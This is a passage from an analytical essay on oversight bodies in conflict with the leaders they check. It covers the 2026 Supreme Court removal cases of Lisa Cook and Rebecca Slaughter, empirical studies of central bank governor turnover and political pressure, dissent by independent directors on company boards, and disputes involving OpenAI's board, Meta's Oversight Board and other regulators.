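A footnote in the ruling allows Trump to try again if he gives Cook proper notice and a chance to respond. In early August 2026 the White House demanded that she answer the allegations (ABC News, *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook after Supreme Court*, 2026). On 9 October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to examine them (Rugaber, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve’s Lisa Cook*, 2026). The name matches a passage in Roberts's opinion, which mentions that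 President Taft once convened a formal committee of inquiry before deciding whether to dismiss two officials. Roberts gave this as an example of a more elaborate procedure than the law requires.

Trump's committee to recommend whether there is cause to dismiss Cook has three members: Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary. Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" in October but didn't at that point rule out her appearing before it, according to ABC News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026) reported that on 6 November the two sides jointly asked the district judge to pause the lawsuit.

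The White House first wanted to hold the hearing that same day, but later moved it to 14 December. Cook will not attend unless the White House changes the arrangements, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). In a letter, her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision Trump had already made. The committee has warned that it may hold her absence against her, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). When asked on 28 October whether he or the Fed would take part, Fed chair Kevin Warsh said "not to my knowledge".

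Refusing to attend carries some risk for Cook. She won in June because she had no chance to answer, and the government can now say that it offered her one and she turned it down. But attending might make a biased panel look fair. If Trump dismisses her again, judges will probably have to decide whether the panel was a genuine hearing. They may also have to decide whether a false statement on a mortgage application, made before she joined the Fed, would be sufficient cause. She could lose on that second point, because the Supreme Court did not adopt the district judge's rule that only conduct in office counts.

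### Why the Fed governor is still there

The two cases are unusually well suited to comparison. They involved the same president and two officials who were both Democratic appointees and had both won in the lower courts. The same nine justices decided both cases on the same day, so none of these factors can explain the different results.

| | Federal Trade Commission | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
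| Grounds for removal in the statute | Three listed failings | "Cause", undefined |
| Length of term | 7 years | 14 years |
| Supreme Court ruling upholding the protection before 2025 | Yes, in 1935 | None |
| Reason Trump gave | His administration's priorities | Alleged mortgage fraud |
| What the government argued | The protection is unconstitutional | The protection is valid, and Trump complied with it |
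| While the case was before the Supreme Court | Slaughter out of her post from 22 September 2025 | Cook in her post |
| Result on 29 June 2026 | Slaughter lost, 6 to 3 | Cook stays while her case continues, 5 to 4 |

Apart from the length of the term, the FTC had stronger protection on paper than the Federal Reserve. The two cases therefore also rule out the simplest legal explanation, that the better-protected official won.

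Trump did worse in court with Cook, whom he accused of fraud, than with Slaughter, whom he accused of nothing, so a stronger reason for dismissal did not by itself bring a better result. The reason still mattered because it changed the question before the Court. The government claimed to have dismissed Cook for cause, so it did not contest the statute that requires cause. It made no such claim about Slaughter and instead challenged the statute that protected her.

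Cook would probably have kept her seat even if Trump had tried to fire her without alleging any cause, as he did with Slaughter. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the Fed governors' protection from removal was unconstitutional, and that the majority answered him by declaring it valid. Accusing Slaughter of neglecting her duties might have made more difference. The justices could have required Trump to hold a hearing, and *Humphrey's Executor* might have lasted a little longer.

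The temporary orders look more like a forecast of the result than a cause of it, because justices deciding whether to suspend a lower court's order consider, among other things, who is likely to win in the end. In May 2025, three months before Trump dismissed Cook, the majority had already volunteered its view of the Fed in a dispute about officials at other agencies, calling it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*. That view may well be why the government chose to allege cause rather than challenge the statute governing her removal.

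The orders still had real effects. Cook stayed in her post throughout, while Slaughter had been out of office for nine months under the September order by the time she lost. A win could not have restored the votes she missed.

The remaining explanations are legal tradition and financial markets, and comparing the two agencies can't separate them. Roberts's stated reason is that the Fed follows the tradition of the first national bank. The founders let private stockholders choose that bank's directors in 1791 because they feared that people would not trust money managed by politicians. The comparison is a slight stretch. The president appointed only five of the 25 directors of the second national bank but appoints all seven Fed governors, and Thomas objected that the early banks did not regulate anyone. The tradition also includes a bank that lost a conflict with a president. Andrew Jackson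 vetoed the second bank's new charter in 1832 and won reelection, and the country then had no central bank for about 80 years.

The historical fit is loose, so the justices' real concern may have been markets, and what they wrote gives some support for this. Roberts did not want to "sow doubt" about one of the world's most important financial institutions, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately about the Fed's importance to the economy, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). Investors who expect a president to control interest rates may also expect higher inflation, a link economists have studied for decades. No comparable group would lose money overnight if the president took control of the FTC.

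Kavanaugh's view matters more than most, because he and Roberts were the only justices in the majority both times. Each of the other seven sided with the official in both cases or with the president in both. Some of the dissents in Cook's case partly objected that the Court was saying too much too early, so not all of them were votes for presidential control of the Fed. Still, the Fed's independence is less secure than the phrase "settled tradition" suggests, because Cook won by one vote. If either Roberts or Kavanaugh had joined the dissenters in June, she would presumably have lost her seat that day.

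In the Fed's case, the tradition of independence and the worry about markets are nearly the same thing, since the early national banks were independent so that lenders would trust them. The Securities and Exchange Commission comes close to a case that would tell the two apart, because it matters a great deal to investors but has no link to those banks. If a president dismissed one of its members during a market panic and the Supreme Court objected, that would be good evidence that markets count for more than history, though *Slaughter* suggests that the Court would not object.

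### Three points out of three

In early March 2025, the FTC had three features that one might reasonably take as signs of an agency's independence, and the Fed had two. Members of both served terms that outlast a president's, and statutes limited the grounds for removing them. The Supreme Court had upheld that limit for the FTC, but it had never had to rule on the Fed's because no president had ever tried to fire a governor.

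The FTC would have kept its perfect score for 15 months after the dismissals, while Slaughter fought for a post in which she mostly could not serve. It would still have two points now, because the Court's ruling did not change the text of the statute, which gives commissioners seven-year terms and lists the same three grounds for removing them. Only Congress can change that text, so an index built from statutes alone would miss the ruling.

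The Supreme Court's recent opinions were a better guide to the outcome of Slaughter's case than the statute, since the justices had been weakening *Humphrey's Executor* for years. But the outcome was still hard to predict. On 2 September 2025 the appeals court wrote that the government had "no prospect of success on appeal", because the Supreme Court had settled the same question 90 years earlier. The appeals court stated the law correctly, as lower courts have to follow precedent even when they suspect it won't last. The Supreme Court suspended Slaughter's reinstatement 20 days after that ruling.

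The FTC's protection was real before her loss. A president who dismissed a commissioner without cause in 1990 would very likely have lost in court. But the commission relied on an outside court to enforce that protection, and it lasted only until the court changed its position. Cook depends on the same court and will have to return to it if Trump dismisses her again after the December hearing.

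## Studies of many conflicts: central banks and company boards

The FTC's terms and statutory protection looked strong until a president ignored them. One case can't show how often that happens. Economists have compared dozens of central banks to see whether what happened to their governors predicts results better than a score for their laws. Central banks suit this kind of study because nearly every country has one, its governor is easy to identify, and governments tend to want low interest rates and cheap loans from it. Inflation then gives a rough idea of who got their way. Here the central bank is the overseer, because it can refuse those requests, and the government is the leadership.

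### A score for the law

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti studied up to 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, from 1950 to 1989. They scored 16 features of each central bank's charter from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more independence. They deliberately ignored how governments applied the law. Each country's overall score for a decade was a weighted average of these scores.

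| Part of the law | Weight | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The governor's appointment, term and dismissal | 20% | A term of more than eight years | The executive can dismiss the governor unconditionally |
| Making policy | 15% | The bank has the final word on its own objectives | The executive always has priority |
| Objectives | 15% | Price stability comes first | The charter doesn't mention price stability |
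| Lending to the government | 50% | The bank may not advance money to the government | The law sets no limit |

West Germany had the highest score in the 1980s, 0.69, and Poland the lowest, 0.10. The United States scored 0.48. The median was 0.33 for industrial countries and 0.34 for developing countries, so on paper the two groups were about equally independent.

Any such score involves some odd choices. A charter with no provision for dismissing the governor gets the top score on that item, while one that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy gets 0.83. But Canada's cabinet could remove Linda Keen at will because the law had no provision for dismissing a president. Later indexes mostly copy the 1992 design, yet Eijffinger and de Haan, in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, found striking differences in how the indexes rate some of the same banks.

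In industrial countries, a higher legal score went with lower inflation. By the estimates of Cukierman and colleagues, moving from Belgium's score of 0.17 to West Germany's 0.69 would cut inflation from roughly 7.5 percent a year to 4. In developing countries, the score did not predict inflation.

Even in the industrial countries, the result came from the limits on lending. The clauses on the governor's appointment and dismissal, on who makes policy and on the bank's objectives did not contribute significantly. This is slightly discouraging for anyone who wants to strengthen an overseer by protecting it from removal. But industrial countries rarely changed their governors, and the statistics can't show whether such protection works if nobody challenges it.

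Inflation may also shape the laws that govern central banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* relays the criticism that a desire for economic stability may lead countries to create independent central banks. Cukierman and colleagues thought this unlikely to distort their results, because charters seldom change. Their argument addresses the concern that a burst of inflation might change the law, but a lasting public dislike of inflation could still produce both a strict charter and stable prices.

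### Counting departures

The second measure in the 1992 study is the turnover rate, the average number of times the governor changed per year. Five changes in 20 years give a rate of 0.25 a year and an average tenure of 1 ÷ 0.25, or four years.

Cukierman and colleagues reasoned that frequent changes of central bank governor let a government pick people who will do what it wants, and may mean it is firing those who resist. They put the danger level at between 0.2 and 0.25 changes a year. Elections in most countries come at least four years apart, so above that level a typical governor leaves before the government does.

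Argentina's turnover rate shows that its central bank governors were less secure in office than the law suggested. The law gave the governor a four-year term, and Argentina's legal score was 0.40, above the median. But by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. The turnover rate for 1950 to 1989 was 0.93, which means an average tenure of about 13 months. No industrial country had a rate above 0.2, while more than half of the developing countries did.

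The study compared turnover with a transformed inflation rate, inflation divided by one plus inflation, so that a few countries with enormous inflation would not dominate the result. On this scale, inflation of 100 percent becomes 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. In developing countries, each extra 0.1 of turnover was associated with an extra 0.028 on the scale. If a country with 11 percent inflation, or 0.10 on the scale, went from changing its governor every four years to every two, its turnover would rise by 0.25. Its predicted figure would then rise from 0.10 to 0.17, or inflation of about 20 percent.

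Whether conflicts or rules predicted inflation better therefore depended on the group of countries. In developing countries, turnover predicted it far better than the law did, while in industrial countries only the law helped. Neither predicted very much. A ranking based on the law and the country's group had a correlation of 0.19 with the actual ranking by inflation in the 1980s, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Adding turnover raised the correlation to 0.25.

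A low turnover rate is ambiguous, because an obedient governor can stay for decades. Iceland had the lowest turnover in the sample, one change in 29 years, and the highest inflation of any industrial country. Turnover rates also count scheduled retirements and firings by the president alike, so they only partly measure conflict.

Cukierman and Webb (1995), in *Political Influence on the Central Bank*, counted only departures that look political. They measured political vulnerability as the share of changes of government followed within six months by a change of governor. In a hypothetical example, two countries each have five changes of government and five changes of governor in 20 years. In the first, every governor leaves at the end of a fixed term, long before or after any change of government. In the second, a new governor follows each change of government within six months. Both have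 a turnover rate of 0.25 a year, but political vulnerability is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

This is closer to what one wants to know, but it still infers motive from timing. A governor's term may happen to end just after an election, and a new government may keep a governor because he already does as he is told.

The 1992 study also includes a measure of open conflict, taken from a questionnaire that specialists answered for 23 countries. One item asked how conflicts between the bank and the government ended. A country scored 1 if the bank had clearly won some of them, 0 if the government always won, and 0.5 otherwise. The full questionnaire index predicted inflation well, and adding the legal score did not improve the prediction. But the conflict item made up only a tenth of the index, so its contribution to that result is unknown. The specialists also knew their countries' inflation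 rates when they answered, and may have rated banks more favorably where inflation was low.

### Do governors cause inflation, or does inflation remove governors?

Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008), in *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?*, objected that high inflation can cause central bank governors to be replaced, so turnover should not be blamed for all the inflation that accompanies it. Using data on governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004, they found that high inflation, elections and political instability each raised the chance that a governor would be replaced in a given year. Once they allowed for the effect of inflation on turnover, turnover no longer predicted inflation to a statistically significant degree, and they concluded that turnover is a poor indicator of central bank independence.

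Cukierman and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They compared each decade with the one before and found effects in both directions, which they called a vicious circle. A decade of 100 percent inflation, compared with one of none, raised turnover in the next decade by 0.27, more than enough to push a country past the danger level. High turnover in one decade also went with higher inflation in the next.

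They also tried to remove the effect of inflation on turnover. They predicted each country's turnover partly from its inflation and turnover ten years earlier, and found that the predicted turnover was still associated with inflation. But this method works only if earlier inflation affects present inflation through turnover alone, and in their own data, inflation in one decade strongly predicted inflation in the next, whatever happened to the governor. On this point, Dreher and colleagues have the stronger argument.

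A more promising response is to look at why each governor left. Vuletin and Zhu (2011) separated types of turnover and found that early removals and replacement by government allies raised inflation, but routine departures did not. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), cites this finding in its literature review and develops the idea much further.

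Bolhuis and colleagues examined all 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. They counted a change as routine if it followed clear rules and earlier news coverage showed no sign of government displeasure or favoritism. All three researchers then read the press coverage of the remaining cases and set aside departures over personal scandals, such as that of the Swiss governor who stepped down in 2012 over his wife's currency trading. They classified 50 of the 132 changes as politically motivated: 45 of the 93 in emerging markets and five of the 39 in advanced economies.

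One of the 50 is Raghuram Rajan's departure from the Reserve Bank of India in 2016. For two decades, every governor there had received a two-year extension after an initial three-year term. Rajan came under public attack and left without one. Legally, his term ended on time, and in a turnover rate his exit would count as one more departure.

Governors who left in politically motivated changes had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 for the others. Those averages correspond to turnover rates of about 0.29 and 0.16. The 1992 danger level falls between the two rates, so it was a decent guess.

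The study then compared forecasters' long-term inflation expectations with each bank's target. In countries without political changes, expectations were close to the target. They were about one percentage point above it where most changes were political, and more than two points above it where political changes were the norm. A legal index of independence had no such relationship with expectations and was nearly unrelated to how often governments interfered with the post.

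To deal with reverse causation, Bolhuis and colleagues dated each change of governor to the month it was announced and tracked the economy for the next two years, comparing it with countries that had not recently changed governors. They also adjusted for earlier movements in inflation, growth, interest rates and the exchange rate. Short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose after politically motivated changes, while interest rates did not move noticeably after routine ones. If inflation had led to these governors losing their jobs, it should have been rising before the announcement, but the study found no significant sign of that.

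This is the best answer so far to Dreher and colleagues, but it is far from conclusive. The estimates for inflation are very uncertain, and political changes are concentrated in a few countries, four of which had at least three-quarters of their changes classified as political. A government may also fire a governor because it expects trouble that doesn't yet appear in the statistics.

Growth also picked up in the short run, so a government that interferes does gain something. Much of the longer-term damage depended on the successor. When the new governor held unorthodox views, such as a willingness to coordinate with the finance ministry, long-term inflation expectations rose by about one percentage point over two years relative to similar countries, but they hardly changed under an orthodox successor. This comparison involves some hindsight, because the classification of governors drew on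 press coverage of their whole time in office. A governor who allowed high inflation was presumably more likely to be labeled unorthodox.

Meanwhile, most legal reforms have continued to give central banks more independence. IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt, cites a count of reforms after 2016 in which 35 increased legal independence and seven reduced it.

### Pressure without a dismissal

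A governor who gives in to political pressure keeps the job, so a study of departures will miss some of the worst cases. Carola Binder has tried to measure the pressure itself. *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder 2021) covers 118 central banks, quarter by quarter, from 2010 to 2018. The data come from regular country reports by two commercial research firms, the Economist Intelligence Unit and Business Monitor International (Binder 2024). Binder searched the reports for accounts of political pressure and coded whether the bank was described as resisting or succumbing.

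In an average year, about 10 percent of the central banks, or roughly a dozen, reportedly faced pressure from the government, which nearly always wanted looser monetary policy. Banks with strong legal independence also came under pressure frequently. Pressure was associated with higher inflation.

Of all these measures, Binder's comes closest to the open conflicts in the earlier cases, because it records both a disagreement and a judgment about who yielded. But it covers only the conflicts that analysts notice, and they can't report a phone call they never heard about. They also probably write more about a central bank when prices are already rising, which makes reverse causation a problem again.

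In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel instead collected archival records of personal contacts between US presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Most such contacts may be harmless, so Drechsel used a known case, President Nixon's pressure on Fed chair Arthur Burns, to help a statistical model separate pressure from ordinary conversation. Such pressure raised inflation strongly. Burns was still chair when Nixon left office, so Nixon's pressure would not have shown up in either the turnover rate or political vulnerability.

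Counting dismissals can also miss changes in how governments behave. *Populism and central bank independence*, by Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, covers about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. Populist governments were no more likely than others to replace a governor before the legal term ended. But when populist rhetoric increased within a country, the legal independence of its central bank tended to fall, by about 4.6 percentage points on one index and 11.7 on another. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that dismissing a governor is risky because investors and courts notice, and that pressure may be enough to get the policy a government wants.

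Their result is awkward for anyone who would throw out the legal scores after reading the IMF paper. Levels of legal independence say little about which countries have well-behaved governments, but a cut in legal independence may still be a useful warning. Someone who watched only the governor's chair would miss it. (Such a person would also have nothing to record about Lisa Cook, who isn't the Fed's chair and still has her seat.)

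### When directors say no

Research on company boards has the opposite difficulty. There are thousands of boards, but most of them argue in private.

Weisbach (1988), in *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover*, studied resignations of chief executives at 367 companies on the New York Stock Exchange between 1974 and 1983. Because companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, he tested whether resignations became more likely after poor share prices and earnings. They did, and the link was stronger where outsiders dominated the board than where the company's own managers did. Share price reactions to the resignation announcements were consistent with directors helping shareholders by removing bad managers.

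In Weisbach's study, a routine metric, the share of outside directors, does predict how a board will act when a manager is failing. The study can't show that adding outsiders would change a given board, since companies that choose independent boards may differ in other ways. Failing managers also have few defenders. OpenAI's directors tried to remove a chief executive whose company was growing very fast and whose staff stood to make a great deal of money, and Weisbach's results give little reason to expect such an attempt to succeed.

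In China, researchers can read the arguments themselves, because listed companies must disclose when an independent director votes against a proposal or abstains, and why. Independent directors typically hold about a third of board seats, so their dissent seldom blocks a proposal, and those who openly oppose one almost always expect to lose.

Even so, dissent is rare. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) compares directors who sat on the same board and voted on the same proposals between 2004 and 2012. This reduces the risk of mistaking the effects of a bad company or proposal for differences between directors. Directors with more at stake in their careers and reputations were more likely to dissent. Dissenters were eventually rewarded with more seats on other boards and a lower risk of punishment by regulators. The companies' governance also improved,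 mainly because shareholders, creditors and regulators learned of the dissent and reacted to it.

In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, Ma and Khanna (2016) found that directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them had left the board, and in the last 60 days before the chair's or their own departure. Many directors evidently speak up when they no longer owe the chair anything, or when the chair can no longer do much to them.

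The two findings are more compatible than they first appear, because a director's future depends partly on the current chair and partly on others who might offer a job or impose a fine. A director benefits from dissenting when those others matter more. Either way, the number of dissenting votes is a poor measure of how many bad proposals a board receives, because it also depends on who is about to leave.

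### Beyond banks and boards

The central bank studies don't justify setting a danger level for turnover at every regulator and review panel. Their threshold comes from the length of election cycles, and researchers can check it against inflation, which every country publishes. Nuclear regulators have no equivalent measure, because serious accidents are so rare that a weak regulator and a strong one may both go 30 years without one.

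There are also too few changes of leadership to give an informative turnover rate. Keen had been president of the Canadian commission for at least seven years when the cabinet removed her, a turnover of at most 0.14 a year, which would be respectable for a central bank in a rich country. The rate becomes informative only after several changes of leadership, and by then the overseer's powers and opponents may be different too.

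Classifying departures by their cause carries over much better to other institutions. It requires a careful reading of what people said before the departure and who came next, but not a long data series. A researcher could classify the departures of nuclear regulators or inspectors general by the same rules that Bolhuis and colleagues used. This would at least show how often governments interfere in different countries, even without an outcome like inflation to compare with the interference.

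Other overseers may also benefit from precise rules like the lending limits, though this is an inference from one kind of institution. A rule that the bank may lend the government no more than 15 percent of its revenue is easy to check, and a government that breaks it can hardly claim to have misunderstood. By contrast, people can argue for years about whether a governor was dismissed for good cause. Meta's obligation to carry out a ruling on a particular post within seven days resembles the lending limit.

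The Chinese results depend most on their setting. Disclosure helped because shareholders, lenders and regulators could act on what they read. OpenAI's safety committee could also publish its dissents, and the two attorneys general would be an obvious audience. So far, though, the public knows only that the committee formally asked for two delays.

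## What the cases share, where they differ and which conflicts never happen

Bolhuis and colleagues compared 132 changes of central bank governor, but the conflicts at OpenAI, at Meta and in the Canadian and US governments are too few for statistical analysis. Comparing them still rules out some plausible generalizations. Meta has three rows in the table below because its disputes with the Oversight Board ended differently. The delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested were not an open conflict, but they are the only known uses of the committee's power.

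| Case | Formal power the overseer used | Who could remove the overseer | Outside enforcer | What leadership could do without the overseer | Who yielded | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Dismissed the chief executive | Only the board itself | None that it called on | Take the staff to Microsoft | The board | Three of the four directors who had voted for dismissal left |
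| OpenAI's safety committee | Formally requested two delays | Apparently the nonprofit's board | Two attorneys general, since October 2025 | Train and test models before release | Managers, without a fight | Nothing publicly known |
| Meta: Trump's account, 2021 | Binding ruling against an indefinite penalty | Trustees and two-thirds of the Board, but not over a ruling | None | Write its own rules | Facebook | A two-year penalty and a new protocol |
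| Meta: Hun Sen, 2023 | Binding order on a video, advice on his accounts | As above | None | Refuse the advice | Meta on the video, the Board on the accounts | Cambodia let Meta go on operating |
| Meta: new content rules, 2025 | None beforehand, advice three months later | As above | None | Change the rules without asking | The Board | Meta consulted the Board about Community Notes abroad |
| Canada's nuclear commission, 2007 | Insisted on a hearing and a safety case | The cabinet, which could end the presidency at will | A court, which later ruled for the government | Pass a law with opposition votes | The commission | The cabinet removed its president |
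| FDA, 2011 to 2013 | Decided to approve a drug for all ages | The president | A federal court, in a lawsuit by other people | Order a refusal | The FDA in 2011, the government in 2013 | The commissioner stayed |
| FTC, 2025 to 2026 | None in particular | The president, by statute only for cause | Courts, until the Supreme Court changed the law | Run the agency with the remaining members | The commissioner | Presidents may dismiss members at will |
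| Federal Reserve, 2025 to 2026 | None in particular | The president, for cause and after a hearing | Courts, so far | Very little, since the Fed sets interest rates | The president, for now | A second attempt to remove the governor |

Where leadership badly wanted to win, overseers prevailed only with a court's support, as the FDA did in 2013 and Lisa Cook did in 2026. Going to court did not guarantee success, as the cases of Rebecca Slaughter and Linda Keen show. The Canadian commission is a partial exception, because it held out against a minister for several days without a judge's help, until Parliament intervened. OpenAI's safety committee may be another, but nobody outside the company knows how much its managers minded the delays.

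Hardly any leader simply ignored a binding decision. Canada's government went to Parliament, Kathleen Sebelius gave an order to a subordinate, and Altman returned only after the board had reversed itself. Trump came closest to open defiance when he dismissed two FTC commissioners for a reason the statute did not allow. Most leaders had an easier option than disobeying, so it is not very reassuring that an overseer has never been disobeyed.

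Protection from removal doesn't predict who wins these conflicts. No outsider could vote out OpenAI's directors, yet three of them were gone within five days. The Mendocino Voice writes that Tasha McCauley resigned, while The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* describes her and Helen Toner as ousted. Both words are defensible, which makes forced departures hard to count. Margaret Hamburg had no protection against the president and kept her post, but she had obeyed. Cook is the clear exception, since she would have lost her seat in 2025 without the statute.

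These nine cases are not all independent evidence, because three concern the same board and the same nine justices decided the last two on the same day.

### Other reasons for winning or losing

An overseer can lose for reasons that have little to do with its authority, and so can leadership.

The emergency made the most difference in Canada, where the government needed opposition votes to pass its law. In an ordinary licensing dispute, the same ministers might well have failed to get them. But the shortage can't explain Keen's later removal. OpenAI also had an emergency, but its staff created it by threatening to leave. The board would face the same threat whenever it dismissed a popular chief executive, so the emergency can't count as bad luck.

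Microsoft was the influential ally at OpenAI. Obama backed Sebelius, and Judge Korman in effect backed the FDA's scientists. An ally counts as part of someone's authority if that ally would help again in a similar conflict. Microsoft would probably have done so to protect its investment. Korman could intervene only because other people had petitioned about an older pill, so the FDA's eventual victory is rather weak evidence of the agency's authority.

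Weak reasons hurt the board at OpenAI and leadership at the FDA. OpenAI's board gave no public examples and had not checked much of its evidence, while the gaps in Sebelius's reasoning made it easy for Korman to attack.

Tactics overlap with reasons, since the board's silence was also a tactical mistake, as was Trump's attempt to dismiss Cook by social media post. A more careful president might have won, and the hearing planned for 14 December may show whether a more careful approach is enough to win.

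None of these explanations accounts for much of Slaughter's defeat at the FTC, which is the hardest of the defeats to blame on circumstances. She had a strong legal argument and won in the lower courts, there was no emergency, and her side made no obvious blunder. She lost because the Supreme Court no longer accepted the rule that protected her.

### Influence without a conflict

In each of these disputes, somebody went ahead despite the risk of opposition. An overseer may have much of its influence before any dispute starts, when a leader drops a plan because they expect the overseer to object. Friedrich (1937) called this the rule of anticipated reactions in *Constitutional Government and Politics*.

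Friedrich's example is a private remark by Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. Asked how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, Crowe replied that it had forced the office to change course only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked the main effect. Officials asked themselves almost daily how Parliament and the public would react, and by guessing correctly they avoided having to retreat. Before the First World War, public opinion had a huge influence without reversing anything. The foreign secretary, Lord Grey, hesitated to make Britain's position clear because he expected the cabinet would have to resign if he did.

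Friedrich concluded that one visible reversal probably means that whoever forced it has influence throughout. This is a bold inference, because a single reversal can also be a fluke, but it can be tested. After OpenAI's board reversed itself, the rule predicts that Microsoft's wishes would influence later decisions, and Altman and others did consult Satya Nadella about new directors. After Facebook gave way over Trump's penalty, the rule predicts that the company would write its policies with the Oversight Board in mind. The protocol for public figures fits that prediction, but the new content rules of January 2025 don't.

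In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) used the same idea to criticize Robert Dahl's study of New Haven. The city had a citizens' commission that neither made its own proposals nor vetoed the mayor's. Dahl concluded that it was virtually powerless, though he had also noticed that the mayor was very good at estimating what it would accept. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the commission might equally well have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose. They did not claim to know which was true. They added that people can dominate without knowing it if nobody has ever seriously challenged them, so interviewing the commission's members might not have settled the question.

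*Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) points out that a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will have a perfect record, but this doesn't show that he has power over Congress. Likewise, a high acceptance rate doesn't show that an overseer has power over leadership. The paper also describes the opposite mistake, in which someone grudgingly does what he thinks another person wants and later learns that the other would never have punished him for refusing. A chief executive might defer for years to a board that would never have acted. The board has some influence as long as the misunderstanding lasts, but a conflict can quickly correct it.

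Some threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would hurt whoever makes them. Bachrach and Baratz point to President de Gaulle of France, who could oppose American policy in Europe while relying on American nuclear protection. The United States could not have withdrawn that protection without damaging itself. OpenAI's board had a similar problem, because dismissing Altman endangered the organization it was meant to protect. A threat by the safety committee to delay a model is milder and more believable.

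However, any inactive overseer can claim to have hidden influence. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the "nondecision" had never become a useful analytic tool. In his view, it confused deliberate covert control with a general bias in how a community works, and required nothing that the study of decisions could not provide. He is right at least that claims of hidden influence need evidence. A dropped plan can leave a draft, an email or a witness, and without any such trace there is little reason to believe the plan existed.

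### Why a conflict breaks out

If leaders anticipate what overseers will do, open conflicts need a special explanation. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (Weingast and Moran, 1983) found systematic congressional influence over the FTC, yet Congress and the commission clashed badly in 1979.

In their shorter account, Weingast and Moran attribute the clash to the turnover of senators after the 1976 election. Congress had started or urged most of the rulemaking that drew criticism, and as late as 1977 it was still scolding the commission for being too slow. Michael Pertschuk, who became the commission's chairman that year, had been chief of staff of the Senate committee that oversaw it and had written much of the law it enforced. When the new senators arrived, the commission had many proceedings under way and couldn't drop them at once, and Pertschuk may also have been stubborn.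 The year 1979 was exceptional, and anyone who studied only that year's hearings would have thought it was normal.

Several of the other conflicts also followed a sudden change. Ilya Sutskever waited until departures had changed the majority on OpenAI's board. Meta rewrote its rules after an election, and the dismissals at the FTC came two months after a new president took office. An overseer that loses such a conflict may have had considerable influence over the previous leadership, or over the same leaders a year earlier.

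Lawyers have a more exact version of the problem. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein asked which legal disputes go to trial and which settle. Klerman and Lee describe the Priest-Klein model in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. The model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's behavior departed from the legal standard. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates with some error where the case falls on the line. They go to trial if the plaintiff rates the plaintiff's chances so much higher than the defendant does that no settlement suits both.

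In symbols, they go to trial when P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub> > (C − S)/J. Here P<sub>p</sub> and P<sub>d</sub> are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win, C is the total cost of a trial, S is the total cost of settling, and J is the sum at stake.

Suppose that $100,000 is at stake and that each side would save $10,000 by settling. They will go to court only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points. In a close case, the plaintiff might put that chance at 50 percent and the defendant at 16 percent. The plaintiff won't take less than $40,000 and the defendant won't pay more than $26,000, so they go to court. If both estimates move the same distance along the line, to where the plaintiff's case is plainly poor, they become about 2 percent and 0.1 percent. Almost any small payment now suits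 both sides, so they settle, even though they disagree about the facts as much as before.

Trials therefore come disproportionately from close cases. Priest and Klein predicted that as both sides get better at judging their cases, plaintiffs will win about half of trials, whatever the law is. If conflicts over oversight worked the same way, overseers who are clearly strong or clearly weak would rarely fight, and we could learn little about overseers in general from the share of fights they win.

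The evidence supports only part of this. According to Klerman and Lee, nearly all studies agree that trials are not a random sample of disputes, but most find that the plaintiffs' win rate differs from 50 percent. Priest and Klein had also assumed that Americans settle about 99 percent of their lawsuits. A better estimate is two-thirds, because judges dispose of many cases without a trial. At that rate the selection is weaker, so we can still learn something about the law from win rates.

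Settlement can remove either the stronger or the weaker cases from view. Studdert and Mello had experts review medical malpractice claims and found that 10 percent of those involving a medical error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those that didn't, so the better claims tended to settle. Klerman found the reverse in private criminal prosecutions of the thirteenth century, when for a time judges took jury verdicts even if the parties had already settled. Juries found defendants guilty in 82 percent of the litigated cases and only 37 percent of the settled ones. Historians of boards and regulators have no comparable record of how the conflicts that never happened would have ended.

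The comparison with lawsuits is loose, since an overseer usually can't accept a payment to drop a dispute. But misjudgment clearly contributed to the conflict at OpenAI, since Sutskever had not foreseen the staff's reaction. If either side had correctly predicted the events of that week, they might have reached a private arrangement, and people would not now cite the board as an example.

### How much silence reveals

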